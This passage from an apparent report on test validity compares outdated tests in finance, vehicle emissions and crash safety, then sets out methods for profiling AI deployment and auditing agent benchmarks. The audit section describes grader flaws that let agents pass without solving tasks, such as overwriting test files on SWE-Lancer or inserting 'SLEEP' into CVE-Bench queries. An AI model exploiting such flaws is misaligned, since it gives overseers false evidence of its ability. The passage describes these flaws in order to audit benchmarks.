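Updating would therefore have brought the warning forward by about three quarters. An even earlier warning would have needed a harsher scenario as well. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters and then fall 11% from peak to trough, but they actually fell almost 18%. With the actual path of prices, the best version of the model gives expected losses of 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. But nobody knew that path in 2006, so OFHEO's scenario may have been reasonable even though it proved too mild.

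The test also left out loans that the companies did not yet hold or guarantee. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a pass in 2005 gave no assurance about those loans. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, reasonably objecting that any assumptions about them would be speculative.

Frame and colleagues attribute the lack of updates partly to transparency. The law required a test that anyone with the data could repeat, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and a material change would have been administratively cumbersome. The companies could work out their capital requirements in advance and had room to take on risks the model missed. They were also powerful, spending $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. This explanation is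 plausible, but it rests on incentives rather than a record of OFHEO deciding against an update.

### Plug-in hybrid cars in the European Union

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or on its engine, so its official emissions depend on how much of the distance regulators assume it covers on the battery. This share is called the utility factor. The EU measures the car in both modes and takes a weighted average:

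official emissions = *U* × (emissions in battery mode) + (1 − *U*) × (emissions in engine mode)

where *U* is the utility factor. The original factors assumed that drivers began each day with a full battery. For a car with an electric range of 70 km, *U* was 84%.

New cars in the EU have had on-board fuel meters since 2021. In March 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids had emitted about 139 grams of CO₂ per kilometre, 3.5 times their official average of 40. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars exceeded their official figures by only about 20%, which suggests that the main problem was the assumed share of electric driving. In 2025 the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated from EU data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted almost five times their official figure. It estimated the real share of electric driving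 at 27%.

The EU had already adopted lower factors in February 2023, after earlier studies of drivers' fuel use found a large gap. The factor depends on the car's electric range divided by a fixed distance. The 2023 regulation raised that distance from 800 km to 2,200 km for new models from 2025, and scheduled a rise to 4,260 km for 2027. The table applies the formula to a car with an electric range of 70 km. The last column assumes a car that emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery.

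| Fixed distance | Assumed electric share | Official emissions (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 84% | 24 |
| 2,200 km | 54% | 69 |
| 4,260 km | 34% | 99 |

The regulators only had to correct the weights, not design a new laboratory test. The correction does not address the fuel that many of these cars burn in battery mode, for example when the driver accelerates hard.

### The small-overlap crash test

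The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organization funded by insurers, has rated cars in frontal crashes since 1995. Its original test simulates a 40-mile-per-hour collision in which 40% of the car's width takes the impact. By the late 2000s most new cars did well in it, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. Either those crashes were too violent for any car to protect its occupants, or the test left out a common kind of crash.

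To find out, IIHS researchers looked at crashes of cars with good ratings (Zuby, 2009, *Full Frontal Crashes*). In one study, they examined 116 people who were seriously injured in the front seats of such cars despite wearing seat belts, and classified the cases by type of impact and injury. Small-overlap crashes, in which only the outer edge of the front hits something, made up 24% of the cases.

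NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 122 fatal frontal crashes of recent cars whose occupants had worn seat belts. A substantial share were too severe to survive. In many of the others, the car's structure had not engaged properly with whatever it hit, for instance because the impact was at a corner or against a narrow object. A car's main energy-absorbing structures sit behind the middle part of its front, so an impact at the outer edge can miss them and push the front wheel back towards the driver. Except where the crash was extremely severe or the victim unusually frail, few if any of the 122 crashes were of the kind that existing tests simulated.

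In the new test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, 25% of the car's front end on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. According to Automotive Fleet, the driver is a Hybrid III dummy. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars:

| Rating | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
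| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS 250/350, Audi A4, Lexus ES 350 |

Eight of the 11 cars received one of the two lower ratings. One Acura earned the top rating and another scored two grades lower, so a buyer could not rely on the manufacturer's name.

For 2013, IIHS kept its existing award for cars that did well in the four older tests and added a higher one for cars that also did well in the new test. Only 13 vehicles earned the higher award at first. Carmakers kept the awards they already had but now had a reason to improve, and they began to consider the new test when they redesigned their models.

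IIHS later checked whether the ratings predicted deaths on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared drivers of cars with different ratings, adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the car's weight. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal cars, although the 5% reduction was not statistically significant. Because the study was observational, some of the difference may be due to other improvements that manufacturers made when they strengthened the corners of their cars.

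The 12% reduction is across all frontal crashes. Small-overlap crashes account for nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injure or kill people in the front seats. If small-overlap crashes also caused a quarter of the deaths, and the better designs helped only in those crashes, the risk in them would have fallen by about 48% (0.12/0.25).

The new test covered only the driver's side, and IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) found that cars with good ratings did not always protect the front passenger equally well in a crash on the other side. IIHS also updated its older frontal test by adding a dummy in the back seat. In June 2023, none of five small crew-cab pickups earned a good rating in the updated test, according to IIHS's *News releases*.

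IIHS revises its tests when its crash studies reveal a problem. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for European buyers, now revises its test procedures every three years, starting in 2026. A fixed cycle lets testers reconsider a test without first proving that it has failed, though they still need crash data to decide what to change.

### The military and civil cases compared

The table includes the military cases from the previous section. The delays run from different starting points, so they should not be averaged.

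| Case | Assumption that broke | Signal that revealed it | Delay until the test changed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Crews run the system for only a few hours | Data from Israeli recorders | Endurance test at a later date; new software reached Dhahran 15 days after the data arrived | Corrected clock software and an endurance test |
| Mark 14 | A torpedo that passes under the ship will destroy it | Holes in a fishing net | Six weeks from Lockwood's first trial to the Bureau's own | Redesigned depth mechanism |
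| Night bombing | Crews know where they dropped their bombs | Photographs from the aircraft | Weeks from the raids to the Butt Report | Photographic checks, then radio navigation |
| Crash dummy | The main force comes from the front | Injuries from bombs under vehicles | About 12 years from the start of the project to accredited software | New dummy (WIAMan) based on tests with cadavers |
| Excalibur | GPS signals reach the shell | Hit rate below 10% | Not public | Not public |
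| Ariane 5 | The flight path resembles Ariane 4's | Loss of the rocket | 45 days to the board's recommendations | Trajectory data in specifications and tests |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Borrowers default as they did before 2000 | Defaults at four to five times the forecast | No change in about six years | None; the government suspended the requirement |
| Plug-in hybrids | Drivers charge the battery every day | Records of real fuel use | About eight years from the 2017 test to the first lower factors | Lower assumed share of electric driving |
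| Frontal crashes | The car's main structure takes the impact | Deaths and injuries in well-rated cars | About three years from the crash studies to the new test | An additional test at the car's corner |

In each of these cases, testers found the problem by looking at actual use or, for the Mark 14, by measuring something the original trials had left out, rather than by repeating the existing test. The information was often available before the worst damage. Ariane's engineers had the predicted trajectory, and OFHEO could have compared its forecasts with new defaults every quarter.

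### The selection problem

These nine cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often tests go out of date. A rocket explosion leads to an official inquiry, but when an old component works on a new rocket, nobody writes a report about how well its earlier tests carried over. Suppose engineers reuse 1,000 components, relying on old tests, and five fail badly. Someone who reads only the five accident reports will conclude that old tests are usually misleading, even though they were good enough in 99.5% of cases.

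The same problem affects warning signs. Ariane's engineers replaced real equipment with a simulation, but so do many engineers whose projects succeed. Lions's board considered this reasonable if earlier tests had fully covered the equipment. To learn how much a simulation adds to the risk, a researcher would need to know how often successful projects also used one.

These cases include some evidence of success. NHTSA's review suggests that cars were protecting people well in the kinds of frontal crash that the older tests covered, so IIHS had good reason to keep its original test when it added the new one. To estimate how often tests still work when reused, a researcher would have to choose a set of reused tests before knowing the outcomes and follow all of them.

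## Finding out how AI systems are being used now

To judge whether a benchmark still fits how people use a system, an evaluator first needs a profile of use. The profile lists the deployment modes people have adopted, what each involves and its share of activity. These shares are the *u* values in the formula for the test-use gap. No single source gives a complete profile, so an evaluator has to combine several and know what each one leaves out.

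### What to record

Seven features distinguish most deployment modes. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a company's software overnight.

| Feature | What to record | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the task | A person, a timer, another program or another agent | A timer, at midnight |
| Length of unattended run | Time and number of actions between one human contribution and the next | Six hours, 400 actions |
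| Tools and permissions | What the agent can read, what it can change and which changes nobody can undo | Reads and edits code but cannot release it |
| Memory across sessions | What the agent carries over from earlier runs | Its notes from previous nights |
| Number of agents | How many work at once and whether they share files or messages | One coordinator, four helpers |
| Kind of user | Occupation, experience with the tool and knowledge of the task | Experienced programmers |
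| What a person approves | Every action, the plan, the result or nothing | The finished changes, next morning |

The evaluator should measure run length in both time and number of actions, because a faster model does the same work in fewer minutes. The evaluator should also record all seven features for each session, since separate averages can hide important combinations. If 20% of sessions run unattended for more than an hour and 20% can make payments, the share that does both could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

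### What developers' records show

AI companies have the most detailed records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in one turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed at about 45 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users arrived or because people went back to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

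A single 45-minute turn takes as long as 60 median turns and gives the agent far more opportunity to build on its own mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at the median would have wrongly concluded that use was stable.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

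Anthropic knows less about products that other companies build on its models. It sees their individual tool calls (a model's requests to run a tool) but can't reliably link them into sessions. In a sample of 998,481 calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Because the sample was drawn by call, an agent that makes 200 calls in a run counts 100 times as much as one that makes two. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations, so the sample may include tests as well as ordinary use.

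A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. The mix of work changed quickly:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
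|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing and data analysis | About 10% | About 20% |

A benchmark of only bug fixes would have matched a third of these sessions at the start and less than a fifth by the end. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". This is a serious gap in a profile of use because nobody is there to correct the agent during such a run.

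### What the builders of agents report

A survey can reach systems that run on many companies' models. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 306 survey responses and analysed the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. The work ran from April to November 2025.

Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for substantially more steps. The interviews suggest that teams deliberately limited their agents to keep them reliable. About 92% of the systems served people rather than other software, and company employees were the main users of 52%.

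Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. The other five built their own benchmarks. Teams in regulated fields lacked public data, so they needed expensive datasets written by experts. Where each client wanted something different, a standardized benchmark was not feasible, so teams used A/B tests and client feedback instead. These teams therefore have evidence about use that the developers of public benchmarks never see.

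The step counts can be consistent with Anthropic's figure of 10 actions per prompt and occasional runs of over 100, because the two sources count different things. Pan and colleagues count each system once, however many users it has, while Anthropic counts sessions of one popular product. A "step" in a survey answer may also contain several actions. The results can both be right if most systems are tightly controlled but the few with long runs are also the most heavily used.

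Even with a random sample, 60 answers would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers instead recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course and professional networks, and they warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey is better evidence about why teams restrict their agents than about what share of all agents run for fewer than 10 steps.

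### What outsiders can collect

Public chat collections let anyone read the conversations and check how a researcher classified them. The best known is WildChat, a set of conversations between people and AI chatbots that can also serve as a base for forecasts. However, its mix of users can make it a poor guide to how other AI systems are used. In 2026, three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat before Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, is closer to agentic work but covers only coding.

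Questions on forums and social media are a more indirect source. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected such questions for *LiveAgentBench*, kept those that required tools and could not be answered by a simple search, and rewrote many so that they had one fixed answer. Where a category had no suitable question, annotators wrote one from their own experience. The benchmark shows some of what people want from agents, but not how often they want it, because the questions were so heavily filtered.

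The choice of source can change the answer completely. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, compares several usage studies by the share of activity that belongs to computing and mathematical occupations:

| Source | Period | Unit | Computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | January–September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet browser agent | July–October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
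| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | Usage | 36.6% |
| Claude API (access for developers) | November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | May–November 2025 | Tokens (pieces of text) | 58.0% |
| Public agent tools | November 2024–February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

These figures differ in product, date, unit and method, so averaging them would be meaningless. An evaluator should use the source closest to the claim being tested. For a hospital's scheduling assistant, a month of the hospital's own logs would be more informative than any row of this table.

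Public data also misses closed products. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tracks 50 agents through installs, downloads and similar data. It gives OpenAI's Codex an adoption score of zero because Codex has no public code repository, package or extension for it to count. The score should be left blank instead, as it should be for a mode that hasn't been tested.

Outsiders know least about how AI is used inside the AI companies. Anthropic has released a few figures about its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic has also announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote largely autonomously over 11 days, about 350 times as long as the 45-minute turns at the extreme of ordinary use. Because a company chooses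 which projects to announce, this one doesn't show how common such long runs are among its staff.

### How many sessions to sample

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction *r* of sessions. The probability that *n* independent sessions all lack it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that probability has to fall to 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is about −*r*. So a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 sessions takes about 3,000 sessions to find.

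Now suppose it occurs only in a mode that makes up 0.5% of traffic. Its rate across all traffic is 0.005 × 0.001, or five in a million, so a random sample would need about 600,000 sessions, of which only about 3,000 would come from that mode. An evaluator who samples within the mode needs only those 3,000.

New modes of use should therefore have their own samples. The evaluator still needs a random sample of all traffic to estimate each mode's share, but it can be much smaller than one that also has to measure failure rates. Among 10,000 random sessions, about 50 would come from a mode with a 0.5% share, which is enough to estimate that share to within about 0.14 percentage points. The evaluator can then combine the failure rates from the separate samples, weighting each by its mode's share.

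Researchers can often identify a mode from logs without reading the conversations, using details such as the run length, the list of tools or the number of human messages. But they can't draw a separate sample from a mode they haven't noticed, so it helps to examine the sessions in the random sample that fit no existing category. Anthropic built its analysis tool, originally called Clio, partly for this purpose. It groups conversations by topic without a predefined list of what to look for.

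The 3/*r* rule is a minimum. It assumes independent sessions, and 3,000 sessions from 30 customers contain much less variety than 3,000 sessions from 3,000 customers. It also gives only a good chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. To measure its rate with a standard error of about 20% of that rate, an evaluator needs roughly 25 cases, or 25,000 sessions within the mode. Someone also has to check the sessions a classifier flags, because if it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions, 3,000 sessions will produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases.

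### Privacy limits

Checking flagged sessions usually means reading conversations that may contain medical, legal or business secrets. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, no person read the conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each one, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. This protects users but makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. It recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable".

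Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. The pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so its results showed little about agents inside businesses. Anthropic also drops any category with too few conversations or users. If the minimum were 50 conversations, the behaviour from the previous example would be dropped, because it would appear only about once in a sample of 250,000. Finding 50 cases would take about 10 million sessions sampled at random, or 50,000 sampled from within the mode. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, so new modes would take even longer to appear in the results.

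The reason for this caution is that aggregated summaries can leak private facts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed this on a local copy of the system with synthetic medical chats. An outside team that Anthropic engaged tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and could not, but *CLIOPATRA* disputes that this audit rules out such leaks.

Much of a profile does not depend on what people said, though. A company could group sessions by run length, permissions and number of agents, and publish the count for each group without summarizing any conversations. It would still have to merge very small groups, but evaluators would learn most of what they need about deployment modes.

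### Signs of a mode that has not arrived

Traffic data cannot reveal a way of using AI that nobody has adopted yet, but other evidence of new uses often appears before they become common.

Stein, for example, examined 177,436 public tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar connection in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August, so an evaluator who noticed the first tool would have had four to eight months to prepare. Tools for taking action, rather than for reading or analysing information, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of MCP servers (programs that offer these tools) with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February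 2026.

Stein notes that a download does not show that an agent ever used the tool, and that private tools are missing from the data. General-purpose tools are also uninformative, since an agent can use a browser to read the news or to buy shares. The calendar example is also weak evidence because it was chosen after the outcome was known. Many public tools probably never led to a major product, and nobody can say how reliable the signal is without counting them.

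Product announcements give a firmer date because companies use them to state when a feature will reach users. New permissions deserve as much attention as new models because a setting that lets an agent act without approval can very quickly create a new deployment mode. Internal pilots are useful to evaluators with access to them. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often released agents inside their own organizations first, where mistakes did less harm and experts could supervise.

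The evaluator can't tell from these signs how large a mode's share will become, but can enter a range in the profile, such as 1% to 10% of sessions within six months, and replace it with a measured share once traffic arrives. If even the low end would matter, for example because the agent can move money, work on a test should start before there is any traffic to sample.

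## Comparing an existing test with actual use

Once evaluators have a profile of use, they can check an existing benchmark against it. They start with the claim and its assumptions, as Kane recommends. Then they compare the benchmark's tasks with the profile and work out how much the untested parts could change the result.

### The claim and the test's assumptions

A hypothetical company has an AI assistant for staff expenses. Employees ask it in a chat window about the rules, and it files and corrects claims in the finance system. It recently started working through the backlog overnight. It fails 1.3% of tasks on the company's benchmark.

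The claim "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to check. A usable claim specifies the system, the use, what counts as a failure and the maximum failure rate. An example is "With the current model and harness, fewer than 3% of next quarter's requests will end in a wrong answer or a wrong payment." The evaluator can then ask what must be true for a score of 1.3% to support the claim.

Much of the difference between a test and actual use comes from conditions that the test's designers assumed. Some of these conditions are in the documentation, but others appear only in the harness code.

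| Assumption | Where to look | A use that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are short | Limits on time and number of actions | A job that runs all night |
| Tools always work | Tool list and mock services | A live finance system that times out |
| Every task starts clean | Reset between tasks | An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions |
| One agent works alone | Number of agents the harness starts | Several agents that edit the same records |
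| The user is honest and clear | Instructions for simulated users | An employee who claims for the same dinner twice |
| The harness stays the same | Version, prompts and context settings | A product update that changes what the model remembers |

The assumption about users is hard to test because, as Tabassi and colleagues point out, simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones. They add that an agent with a memory may treat two users very differently, so a single score for a generic user can hide a large difference. Task descriptions also contain assumptions. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a task that omits a file path the grader later expects. An agent may fail it only because it guessed the path wrong, whereas in actual use it could have asked.

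### The coverage matrix

The evaluator now makes a table with a row for each deployment mode and a column for each kind of work. A cell counts as tested only if the benchmark includes that work in that mode, under conditions close to those in the profile. If the conditions differ, the evaluator should note the difference in the cell. Cells stay empty where the benchmark doesn't include that work in that mode.

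| Mode | Share of use | Share of test | Explaining the rules | Filing or correcting a claim | Refusing a request that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 90% | Tested | Does not occur | Different conditions: simulated users never argue |
| Tool use | 30% | 10% | Tested | Different conditions: the mock finance system always responds | Different conditions: no forged receipts |
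| Long unattended runs | 20% | 0% | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Suppose the assistant failed 1% of the chat tasks and 4% of the tool tasks. The benchmark's overall failure rate is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

Using the shares from actual use instead, and writing *x* for the unknown failure rate on long runs, gives:

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.2*x* = 1.7% + 0.2*x*

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 100%, the total lies between 1.7% and 21.7%. Correcting the weights changed the result by 0.4 percentage points, but the empty row could add up to 20. The company can't yet say whether it meets its 3% limit.

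The company can find out without knowing *x* exactly. The total stays below 3% if *x* is below 6.5%, because 0.2 × 6.5% = 1.3%. Using the formula for sampling rare behaviour, the company could be 95% confident that *x* was below 6.5% after 45 independent long runs without a failure. A plan that allowed for one failure would need 72 runs.

This calculation treats the 4% for tool use as exact, although the company measured it with a mock finance system. If the live system doubled the rate to 8%, the total would be 2.9% before counting any long runs. Then *x* would have to be below 0.5%, and showing that would take about 600 long runs without a failure. Repeating the tool tasks on a realistic copy of the finance system first would take much less effort.

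Small samples cause a similar problem. If the benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 100 of them involve tools. The assistant failed four of those, so its true failure rate on tool use could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. This uncertainty hardly affected the original score because tool use made up a tenth of the test, but it matters three times as much after reweighting. The matrix should therefore also record the number of tasks behind each cell.

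### What audits of benchmarks have found

The evaluator in this example knows what the benchmark contains and how it was scored, which is often harder to establish for published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark's developers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their conclusions. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

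Four of their results bear directly on the matrix:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their tasks from material that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.
- 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

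Building a benchmark from easily available material can leave gaps that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple because students sit it without calculators. A model's results on AIME would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers. In a coverage matrix, "mathematics" would look tested unless someone split the column by the size of the numbers.

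Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a cell's failure rate is precise or based on just four failures.

The review covers papers up to 2024, so it describes older benchmarks better than the newest tests for agents. It also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. One main reviewer coded each paper. A second reviewer coded a sample of 46, and agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less certain than the general finding. Bean and colleagues turned their eight recommendations into a checklist, which evaluators can also apply to existing benchmarks. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for every skipped item.

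Tests of agents need further checks because agents' results are harder to grade. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. They built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around these requirements and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

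| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software features | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 percentage points too high |
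| WebArena, tasks on websites | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 percentage points too low for one agent |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the tasks. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing and should be part of any audit. Scoring faults can also make a system look worse than it is, as happened on OSWorld.

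Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delays. The grader checked the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points.

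Developers have begun to report on their own benchmarks in this way. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist's three parts to a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts that the developers then closed, and the paper identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main remaining gap. A self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but evaluators can use it to decide where to look for problems.

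A benchmark can satisfy the whole checklist and still have an empty row in the matrix. The checklist advises developers to make scores repeatable by clearing all leftover data between tasks and freezing the environment at release. But clearing the data removes the conditions that an agent with memory works in, and a frozen copy of a website becomes less accurate as the real site changes. Changes to the live websites in OSWorld broke its grader, while frozen copies would have kept the grader working but hidden those changes. The evaluator should accept these precautions but record them as differences from actual use.

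Language models can automate some of this auditing. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), IBM researchers used them to judge tests for customer-service agents. The models rate whether each task's expected answer fits the request and the company's written policy. They also identify which policy rules the request would break. A test's coverage is the share of rules that requests in at least three tasks would break.

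To test the measures, the researchers had five models of different strength write benchmarks for an airline and a shop. The measures usually ranked the stronger models' benchmarks higher, and scores fell when the researchers swapped expected answers between tasks. The ranking test is partly circular because it assumes that stronger models write better benchmarks. The researchers also compared the judges' ratings with a human's, but they used only one person and 50 tasks, and the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67.

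They then examined the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, a manually written successor to τ-bench. One judge put coverage at 31% and the other at 46%, so the figure is imprecise, but both found that most rules had fewer than three challenging tasks. This is partly because the benchmark is small. At the lower estimate of 0.38 broken rules per task, there are 19 in all, enough to challenge at most six rules three times each.

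For the expense assistant, this method could fill in the column on refusals. But it gives a rule that comes up every day the same weight as one that comes up once a year. An evaluator with traffic data could weight the rules by how often they come up in real requests.

### One model, two harnesses

Even with sound tasks and a correct grader, a result can depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

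The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can continue.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

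| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness affected both the scores and how much they depended on the reasoning setting. Changing the setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the Provider Adapter. Someone who had tested in just one harness would have misjudged how much the setting matters in the other.

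OpenAI had already explained the likely cause for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

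ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the plain harness as well, because a harness can contain its builders' own solution to a task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, are general features of its products and contain no hints about the games.

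The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The scores of 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at its best show how well Astra plays these games with the features OpenAI provides for it. A company that has built its own harness cannot rely on any of these scores and has to run the test in that harness. The scores also come from closed games with fixed rules, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would do open-ended work such as managing a company's expenses.

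TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many early reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, made a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, an improvement of about 55 points rather than 92.

### Filling empty cells with published studies

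An evaluator with an empty cell in the matrix may look for a published study to fill it, but such studies often test older models and leave out the settings needed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identifies 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It compares the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

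The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about four points a year. In early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, from 2024.

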